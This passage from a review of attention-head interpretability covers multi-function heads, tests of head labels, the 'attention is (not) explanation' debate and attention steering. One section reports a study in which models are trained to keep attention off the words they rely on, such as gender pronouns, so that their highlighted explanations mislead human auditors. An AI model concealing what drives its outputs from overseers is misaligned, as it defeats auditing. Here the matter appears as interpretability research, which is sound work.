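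On broader text, Luger and colleagues found the same head doing two other things. Both result from how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides words and numbers. It splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" back to "interpret". It also splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1".

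This head probably combines the pieces of a number that was split into tokens, though on a printout it could look like a head that compares two numbers or reads the latest numeral. The token "776" has the same vector in "1776" as in "776 people", so the model needs to add information from the "1" before later layers can treat that position as a year. Head 0.7 in GPT-2 does something similar when it attends from "iens" to "sap". The attention from "776" happens only once "776" is already in the text, so it can't explain why a model would write "776".

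A head may process tokens similarly even when they look different to a person, so three kinds of token pair need not mean three behaviours. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the pairs where its output was largest. They plotted each set on a flat chart using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. They coloured each point by a simple rule about its tokens, such as whether the earlier token was "1" and the next one a three-digit number. PCA didn't use these rules, yet the three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs.

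Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to prove them, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the attention score. But they are fairly confident that the three behaviours are separate, and nearly all the examples they looked at fell into one of them.

A head can do unrelated jobs and keep their results separate because its output can point in many directions. It can write line widths along some directions and years along others. A single neuron in an MLP layer always writes along the same direction, so later layers can distinguish its meanings only with the help of other neurons. Luger and colleagues haven't established whether this head's output alone is enough for later layers to distinguish its three jobs.

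### The limit at 1986

For individual years, QK attribution paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the specific three digits that followed. This suggested that the head joins the two parts of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, which they do not explain.

The prompt up to and including the "1" is the same for every year, so the key at "1" can't have changed. The cause must be in the three-digit token. Either its query matches the key at "1" less well from "987" onwards, or its own key draws the attention instead. The limit also shows that the head doesn't simply always attend one token back, since the "1" is just as close in 1987. Comparing the attributions for 1986 and 1987 would be a sensible next step.

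### A marker from computer code

A head's behaviour outside the original task can affect the task itself. Gurnee and colleagues looked at how the heads that help Haiku count characters behave on other text. In some passages, heads that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline attended to "@@" instead. This string is a marker in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, and may be a sensible place to start counting from.

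They then put "@@" into a passage of ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the previous newline and the "@@", and the model's prediction of a line break got worse. They also inserted 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from 0.79. A few lowered it a lot, and most of these, such as ">>" and "||", also come from code. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to affect the prediction more.

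Someone who had studied these heads only on prose would have had no reason to expect this. It is less clear whether this counts as a second job, because "find the place to count from" describes both cases.

### Selecting answers, or finding what to repeat

The same question applies to the answer selection head. In multiple-choice prompts, it attends to the option with the "correct answer" feature and copies that option's letter. But none of the passages where it attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. PCA didn't help either, because the head's vectors formed one continuous cloud.

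Luger and colleagues therefore looked at feature pairs in other examples, including a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit always copied whatever was stored at the attended position. The QK circuit always matched a key feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a query feature for being about to produce such content. The features were different in each example. The query feature for multiple choice, for instance, was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

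So the head could have either one behaviour that works on many kinds of content or many behaviours that happen to share a template. To decide between them, Luger and colleagues asked which features the head processes similarly. If $d_u$ and $d_w$ are the directions of two features, their similarity on the key side is the cosine of the angle between $d_uW_K$ and $d_wW_K$.

Suppose that in a much simplified model, the direction for "correct answer" is (1, 0) and the direction for "sentiment that applies" is (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the head's key matrix adds the two entries together, it maps both directions to 1, and their cosine becomes 1. This head then can't distinguish the two features, although the rest of the model still can.

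In Haiku, the features closest to "correct answer" in the answer selection head's key space were other kinds of relevant content, although they were nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. The query side gave a similar result. When the researchers made the same comparison for a year feature in the line width head, its nearest neighbours were all about years. This contrast is their main reason for thinking the answer selection head has a single, broad behaviour.

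They call this their best guess. They had looked at only a handful of examples, and they lacked a description precise enough to check against the rest. The second problem seems more serious, because almost anything a head copies could be described as relevant content, so it's hard to say what example would count against the label. The similarity test can also mislead, because the key space has far fewer dimensions than the ten million features in the dictionary, so some unrelated features will end up close together by chance. The year feature shows that neighbours aren't always a random mixture, but it is only one comparison.

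### The city that doesn't belong

A third head, from the middle layers, mostly attends between places, people and teams. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head was avoiding the obvious match, so they wrote sentences to test this. In these, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

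They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If nationality made no difference, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights suggest how it does this. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key to remove what all countries or all cities have in common. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

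The head lowers the scores of the local cities, which is why Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. Because the softmax turns scores into shares of attention, lowering those scores raises the foreign city's share, and the query doesn't need to contain anything about foreign cities. If each of the four local cities scores −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention that goes to the five cities, and each local city gets about 9%.

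On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's examples weren't about places, and in others it attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. The 98% result, which comes from sentences built for the purpose, is therefore weak evidence of how often the same rule explains the head's attention elsewhere.

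### Zambian features on the word "a"

One example from ordinary text seemed to make no sense. At "Ivory", the first word of "Ivory Coast", the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

In the QK attribution, the largest feature pair joined an "Ivory Coast" feature at "Ivory" with a "Zambian" feature at "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attended from "a" to the charity's name and found one in an earlier layer. That head wrote the same Zambian features into the residual stream at "a", which is another case of K-composition.

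The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and left the rest of the text unchanged.

| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The word "a" was the same every time, so the word alone can't explain the 0.87. Same-set suppression would explain the low values for Zambia and Lusaka if the position of "a" contains information about Zambia from earlier in the text. Anyone reading the attention pattern without the features would probably have taken this for noise.

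The position of "Ivory" also held information beyond the word itself. The head computed its query before the model had processed "Coast", so the "Ivory Coast" feature must have come from the earlier text and the model's prediction of what would follow.

This explanation still has gaps. For half of the other African countries, the weight on "a" was no more than 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia isn't enough to produce a weight of 0.87. It's also unclear why the head read the information at "a" rather than at the charity's name, where it came from. The replacements changed only the query side. Replacing the charity with a Kenyan one, or removing what the earlier head wrote at "a", would test directly whether the Zambian features drew the attention.

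### Heads with several functions in other models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how common such heads are in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer. Each feature's direction then consists of one segment per head, and the length of a segment shows roughly how much that head writes of the feature. If $d_{i,k}$ is the segment of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

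$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For each of the 144 heads, they read through the ten features with the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

They confirmed this for head 10.2 without using the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it repeats digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 increased the prediction error most on both tasks.

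The 90% figure could be too high or too low. A head with ten related features may have other functions that a longer list would show. But a reader might well have counted multiple choice, sentiment and dialogue as three unrelated functions, although Luger and colleagues lean towards treating them as one.

Head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, which finds the next item in a sequence, has a second function that is easier to separate. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 random passages and collected every prediction that got worse when they removed the head's direct contribution. Cases where the correct token was the successor of one the head attended to accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. In other cases, the head helped with acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copied a token, or favoured a later member of a sequence without finding the exact successor. Another 28.7%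 fitted none of these descriptions. The name "successor head" accurately describes what this head can do, but it covers well under half of the measured benefit.

The number of jobs a head has also depends on how finely researchers divide them. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve categories, such as the previous token, sentence starts and content words far back. Excluding attention sinks, the median head gave only 23% of its attention to its main category, and the study classed 1,005 heads as diffuse. But when it merged the categories into four families, 191 heads read almost entirely from nearby tokens. Because the categories describe where attention lands rather than what it is for, a head that finds content to repeat would seem to have several jobs if that content was sometimes a number and sometimes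 a word far back.

### Testing a label

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it. Ablation alone can't correct a bad name because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, it doesn't show which of a head's functions mattered.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a better test in its study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found that this head made the right answer less likely on several narrow tasks. The paper explains these findings as one behaviour. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This hurts the prediction in the examples those tasks used, but it can help elsewhere. After "All's fair in love and", for example,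 earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

To test the label, McDougall and colleagues turned it into a restriction on the head:

1. At each position, the head could pass on information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. Averages replaced the rest.
2. What it passed on from a token could only lower that token's own logit.

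They compared this restricted head with one whose direct effect they had removed completely. With $D$ as the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones, the share of the effect that the label explains is

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}.$$

On a large collection of web text, restricting the head in both ways preserved 76.9% of its effect. For example, if removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 on this measure, restricting it would change them by about 0.023. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so the label seems to miss more about what the head writes than about where it reads. The label also leaves out exactly when the head suppresses a token and how strongly.

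A test like this requires a description that makes predictions, which the answer selection head doesn't yet have. Researchers also need to check both whether the description fits when the head is active and whether the head is active when it should be. Kissane and colleagues did this for a single feature that predicts "board" from an earlier repetition, and found 68 misses in a million tokens. For a head, the sample should include weak attention as well as strong, because a tool that shows the strongest examples first may leave out a minor function.

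Ordinary text isn't enough, though. Luger and colleagues found the limit at 1986 only when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, and they found the line width head's two extra jobs only when they looked beyond line breaks. Text from the tasks where the head matters least can be as informative as text from the task it is named after.

Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test for a head with separate jobs. They would replace the line width head with three heads that each have one behaviour, and check whether the three together reproduce the original's output. They have not yet run this test, and it would not settle cases in which several heads share a job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into parts that can cross the boundaries between heads, and the parts it found in attention layers usually did. Even a behaviour as simple as attending to the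 previous token was spread over several heads. A label for any one of those heads could pass every test and still describe only a fraction of the computation.

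## Changing the attention and watching the prediction

If a model gives an answer because it attended to a particular word, moving its attention to other words should change the answer. In 2019 several groups tested this on models that classify texts but disagreed about what the results meant. In one later experiment on language models, extra attention to function words such as "of" and "the" brought no overall gain, but in others, extra attention to an instruction made models much more likely to follow it.

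### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They reasoned that, if so, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that goes through a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ at each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $a_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted average:

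$$\hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\theta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t h_t\Bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $\theta$ is a trained vector, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. They also trained a simpler model for comparison, in which $h_t$ depends only on word $t$.

Seven of the tasks had two possible answers. They covered the sentiment of film reviews (single sentences in the SST dataset, whole reviews in IMDb), drug reactions in tweets, news topics, and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries about 2,000 words long. The other tasks were answering questions about news articles or short artificial stories, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

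Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings and is 1 when they have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives average values of $\tau$. For tasks with classes, these averages cover only the first of the two classes.

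| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simpler model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment, reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The agreement is much better in the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because the BiLSTM may mix information from every other word into each position before the attention layer weighs it. A high weight on "waste" is then a weight on a vector that may summarise the whole review.

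Irrelevant words could also add noise to the rankings and lower $\tau$. But noise should affect the other two measures too, and those two agreed with each other better than with attention on almost every task. *Order in the Court* (2021) compares explanation methods and describes them in its subtitle as "prone to disagreement", so a low correlation with any one of them is weak evidence on its own.

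In the second part of the study, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights directly. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and kept every $h_t$ fixed. The prediction often barely moved, even when one word had held most of the attention. For one negative film review, the model attended to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of 0.006.

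They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{a'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(a',a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\bigl(\hat y(a'),\hat y(a)\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the predicted probabilities, and its limit, $\varepsilon$, was 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention to words such as "was", and the prediction was still 0.01.

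This is less surprising given that the model's logit is $\sum_t a_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$, and a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. If the recurrent network has spread the evidence for its prediction so evenly that $\theta\cdot h_t$ is −4.6 at every word, any set of attention weights gives the same prediction. Even when the values differ, the search only has to match one number, and it can adjust 179 weights in an average IMDb review.

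The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary were decisive.

### Two objections and four tests

Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights from outside, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation of a prediction even if others exist.

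The first objection seems stronger. Several explanations can coexist if they only have to be plausible to a reader. But a faithful explanation has to identify which words the model relied on, and two quite different sets of weights can't both be a complete answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that demanding a unique explanation makes sense under this stricter definition.

They proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs for six of the two-answer tasks. The first gives every word the same weight to check whether a task needs attention. Scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

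| Task | Trained attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Sentiment, reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentiment, sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Trained attention makes almost no difference on the last two tasks, so it's no surprise that shuffling the weights did little there. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped these two tasks from the remaining tests.

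The second test measured how much the attention weights vary by chance. Eight models, trained from different random starting values, had similar weights on the SST sentences, but their weights varied a lot on summaries of patients without diabetes. Finding very different weights for such a summary is therefore less impressive than it looks. The variation also weakens the case for attention as an explanation, because two ordinary training runs could highlight different words for the same patient.

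In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed one model's attention weights on a much simpler network, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. The last row below uses weights from the fourth test.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
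| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they aren't arbitrary.

The fourth test answers their own objection to the 2019 search. They trained a whole new model, the adversary, to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text its loss was

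$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{adv}},\hat y_{\text{orig}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,a_{\text{orig}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the KL divergence between the two sets of weights counts.

Such models exist. On IMDb, one adversarial model reached a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, a JSD of 0.409 did not lower the F1, but at 0.646 the F1 fell to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that attention weights are easy to manipulate on several tasks, though they think the earlier search considerably exaggerated how easy because it treated each text separately.

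They also point out that the adversary's weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, and conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that an adversary can't easily imitate. But the adversary may attend to "and" because the BiLSTM has moved information there from the neighbouring "brilliant" before the attention layer. Its weights would then correctly show which positions the model used, but be useless to a network that receives only the word "and". The guide test is good at finding weights that pick out informative words, but it doesn't establish which words the original BiLSTM relied on.

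### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained models to keep their attention away from words that they needed. If $M$ is the share of attention on the forbidden words, they added the penalty

$$-\lambda\log(1-M)$$

to the training loss. It is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

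One of their tasks was to tell whether a short biography describes a man or a woman. The labels came from the pronouns, so a model that ignored pronouns couldn't be right every time. They trained three models: one that applies attention directly to word vectors, a BiLSTM, and BERT, a transformer that reads the whole text in both directions. For BERT, the table gives the attention from the head that attended most to the pronouns. All figures are percentages.

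| Model | Accuracy, pronouns removed | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on pronouns, normal training | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on pronouns, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 | below 0.0001 |

The penalised models are far more accurate than models that can't see the pronouns, so they must still use them. To find out how, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, so its recurrent connections had already carried the information to other positions. The word-vector model's accuracy fell to about 50%. Training had lengthened the pronouns' vectors, which made up for their small attention weights.

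BERT's result is harder to explain. The experimenters had blocked attention between the pronouns and the other words, so the information could reach the prediction only through a special classification marker that attends to everything. An attention weight below 0.0001% could pass that information on only if the vector it multiplied were enormous. Perhaps the marker read the pronouns in a layer that the penalty didn't cover, but the paper traces the workarounds only in the simpler models.

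Hiding the attention sometimes made predictions worse. In the BiLSTM, removing attention from film reviews that had an irrelevant sentence attached lowered accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%. In a recurrent system that translated English into German, cutting the attention on matching words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6. The same system without any attention scored 14.9.

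Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether people would be fooled when attention did not show what a model relied on. They trained BiLSTMs to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using data in which they had made gender a strong clue. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each model with the attended words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although both models relied on it. They also rated the penalised model's misleading highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary model's, at 2.67 against 3.00 out of 4.

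Three people are a small sample, and ordinary language models aren't trained with such a penalty, so we can't infer from this experiment how often attention fails to match reliance in normally trained models. But it does mean an auditor shouldn't accept low attention on a word like "she" as proof that a model ignores gender, especially if the developer chose the training loss.

Pruthi and colleagues summarise a different approach from the same year, in which Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set a trained model's highest attention weights to zero and counted how many they had to remove before the prediction changed. They often had to remove too many for the top few words to count as the explanation.

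### From text classifiers to transformers

The recurrent classifiers' attention weights were unusually easy to replace, partly because the BiLSTM moves information between words before attention begins. A transformer moves information between positions only through attention. Scrambling the attention weights of every head in every layer would therefore leave the last position without the information it needs, and the prediction should fail.

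The second is that most of the tasks had only two answers. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so far fewer sets of weights would leave all of them unchanged. The 2019 results offer weak evidence for this. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights disrupted the answers to questions about CNN articles much more than it disrupted most classifications.

The reason for the weak correlations does apply to transformers, because after the first layer each position contains information from earlier ones, as in the passage where the word "a" carried information about Zambia. Transformers also have many heads, some of which can replace one another, so changing one head's weights may have even less effect than changing those of a classifier's only attention layer. The weights of all heads together, however, matter more in a transformer than in a BiLSTM.

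Sun and colleagues made a Llama-3 model much more likely to answer correctly by restoring the attention pattern of a single head, which is direct evidence that attention weights can be decisive in a transformer.

The dispute has not produced a general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an argument that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) take the middle position that the weights don't directly determine the output but contain information that other explanation methods can use.

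### Extra attention for function words

Dangal and Shakya applied this kind of test to models that predict the next token. Their study, which also measured how attention falls with distance, examined the idea that function words act as relays. An article, preposition or punctuation mark would gather information from the surrounding text, and later tokens would read it from there. If so, more attention to these tokens should help the model use its context.

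They added a constant to the score of every function word before the softmax:

$$a'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h}+B_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im}/\sqrt{d_h}+B_m)}$$

$B_j$ is $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function word and 0 otherwise. They applied this to every head in every layer, with $\delta$ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. They report that with $\delta$ at 2, mean attention on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The table gives the effects in percentage points and the number of runs on different random samples.

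| Model | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant gain, +0.33 at best |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | no significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | harm, −5.03 at worst |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | between +2.82 at 15 tokens and −1.53 at 40 |

OPT gained an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost an average of 0.3 points at distances of 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya put the net effect at roughly zero. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and doesn't control it.

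The experiment is too weak to support such a broad conclusion. All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and each LLaMA model had only two runs. The experiment tested many distances and four strengths, so a few of the significant results in OPT could be due to chance. The paper also doesn't clearly define the outcome it reports in percentage points. It uses "degradation" both for attention that falls with distance and for predictions that get worse, but only worse predictions would be a change in behaviour.

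The check on the attention itself also has a problem. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so if function words held 30% of a head's attention, the weight on each would become about 2.5 times as large. It would rise by only 16–24% if they already held around 80%. The starting value reported for OPT, 0.0113, is also the paper's average for *all* tokens five places back. The check may therefore have averaged over content words too, in which case the real shift towards function words was probably larger. Dangal and Shakya didn't check the shift at longer distances, including 40 to 90 tokens, where the bias brought no benefit.

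Two of their other experiments changed the text instead of the attention. In OPT, replacing the prepositions before a target word usually lowered its probability more than replacing the same number of content words, at distances of 30 tokens or more. In GPT-2, inserting commas at approximate clause boundaries lowered the target's probability by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that function words help because of the information the model computes at their positions, and that more attention can't improve that information.

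That may be right, but the random words went into random places, so the comma's advantage could come from its position. The attention experiment also doesn't rule out that a few heads rely on function words, because it biased all heads at once and could have disrupted other heads that depend on reading something else.

### Steering attention towards an instruction

A similar change to the scores can have large effects when it targets other tokens and fewer heads. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method called PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weight of every other token by 0.01 and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. With $G$ as the set of highlighted tokens and $c=0.01$,

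$$a'_{ij}=\begin{cases}a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j\in G\\ c\,a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad C_i=\sum_{j\in G}a_{ij}+c\sum_{j\notin G}a_{ij}.$$

If the highlighted tokens hold 5% of a head's attention, their share rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0095), or 84%. This is the same as adding $\ln 100$, about 4.6, to their scores before the softmax. Dangal and Shakya used the same operation, but the most they added was less than half as much.

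Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by steering one at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and ranking the heads by how well the model then performed. They kept the heads that ranked high on every task. The table shows the success rate (%) for LLaMA-7B. For the "new task" column, they chose the heads without using the task being tested.

| Measure | Highlighted text | Plain prompt | Three examples added | PASTA, new task | PASTA, known task |
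|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in valid JSON, a data format | instruction | 60.0 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Correct occupation within the JSON | instruction | 54.9 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| "She" and "he" changed to "they" | instruction | 71.8 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Occupation identified from a biography | first sentence | 87.4 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact preferred to old one | new fact | 58.5 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

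Putting asterisks around the instruction, which changes the text but not the attention calculation, reduced the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 60% to 19%. The gains from PASTA would be hard to explain if attention weights had no effect on a transformer's output.

The choice of heads mattered a lot. When Zhang and colleagues steered every head on the JSON task, LLaMA-7B did worse than with no steering at all. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads, because steering more can make the model follow the highlighted instruction but neglect the rest of the prompt. GPT-J, another open model, showed the same tradeoff. PASTA raised its share of valid JSON from 29% to 92% but lowered the share with the correct occupation from 25% to 19%.

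Later methods steer attention differently. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) presents its own method, InstABoost, and describes another, SpotLight. SpotLight steers all heads, but it chooses the bias each time so that the instruction receives at least a set share of the attention. A head that already attends enough to the instruction should then need little or no change, which may avoid some of the damage from treating every head alike.

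*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) introduces SEKA, which adds about 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA. A second version adapts the steering to what the prompt asks for.

PASTA doesn't always help. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tried it with 50 heads on IFEval, a test with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. The recommended factor of 0.01 made performance worse. The study chose the heads from only a few examples, so a poor choice of heads may have contributed to the failure, as well as too strong a setting.

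### When a change should matter

The formula for a head's output explains much of the difference between these results. Let $c_j$ be what position $j$ would add to a logit difference if it received all the head's attention. If an experimenter changes each weight by $\Delta a_j$ and leaves everything else alone, the head's direct effect on the logit difference changes by

$$\sum_j \Delta a_j\,c_j.$$

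The changes in the weights sum to zero, so the result depends only on the differences between the $c_j$. For example, in the text "In 2019 sales rose to 40, and in 2020 to", we could move 0.2 of the invented head's attention from the comma to "40".

| $c_j$ for the comma | $c_j$ for "40" | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the odds of one candidate over the other rise by a factor of 1.8. The second row resembles a BiLSTM in which information about the predicted label is spread across the whole review. In the third row, the information the head reads from "40" has little to do with the choice between the two candidates, and the same may often be true when a head gives extra attention to a preposition.

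Changing a head's attention can also leave the prediction unchanged because other parts of the model supply the same information. An earlier head may already have copied the number to the last position, or a backup head may read it when the first head doesn't. Biasing all heads rules out some of these alternatives, but the helpful and harmful changes can then cancel out. An unchanged prediction is good evidence that the model didn't rely on a head only if the experimenter has checked that the head's attention weights changed and that the same information didn't arrive by another route.

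Successful steering is limited evidence about a model's reasons. Suppose a model answers with the old fact in a prompt and switches to the new fact after PASTA highlights it. The extra attention to the new fact was enough to change the answer. But the original error may have had a cause other than too little attention, such as a strong memory of the old fact from training, which the extra attention outweighed. PASTA also picks heads because steering them works, and they may not be the heads the model normally uses for the task.

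To test whether attention to a token was the reason for a particular output, an experimenter should start from the model's ordinary run and reduce the attention it gave that token. Kamath and colleagues came close to this when they stopped Haiku from repeating "Sally" by changing only the heads' QK circuits.

*Understanding LLM Attention on Useless Numbers in Word Problems*, a student project, gave Llama-2-7B-chat short subtraction problems that each contained one useless number. In one, Jack has 7 coasters, loses 2 to Jill and receives 3 badges, and the model has to work out how many coasters are left. On average, the model attended about equally to the useful and useless numbers, whether or not its answer was right. The students then multiplied the attention scores on the useless number by a constant in every layer. A multiplier of 0.5 improved accuracy, and multipliers slightly above 1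 often made the model answer with the useless number, which is 3 in the coaster problem.

These results are weak evidence. Each point on the curve comes from 30 problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The method also doesn't reliably reduce attention to the useless number, because attention scores can be negative. Halving a score of −4 gives −2, which multiplies the token's weight by up to 7.4. Subtracting a constant from every score on the useless number would lower its weight in every head.

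## Measuring what each token contributed to a prediction

The attention weights of Llama-2-7B-chat couldn't show which number had made its answer to a word problem wrong. Better measures also account for the vector a head reads from each token.

### Counting the vector as well as the weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what a head adds from each position:

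$$\lVert a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}\rVert=a_{ij}\,\lVert x_jW_{OV}\rVert$$

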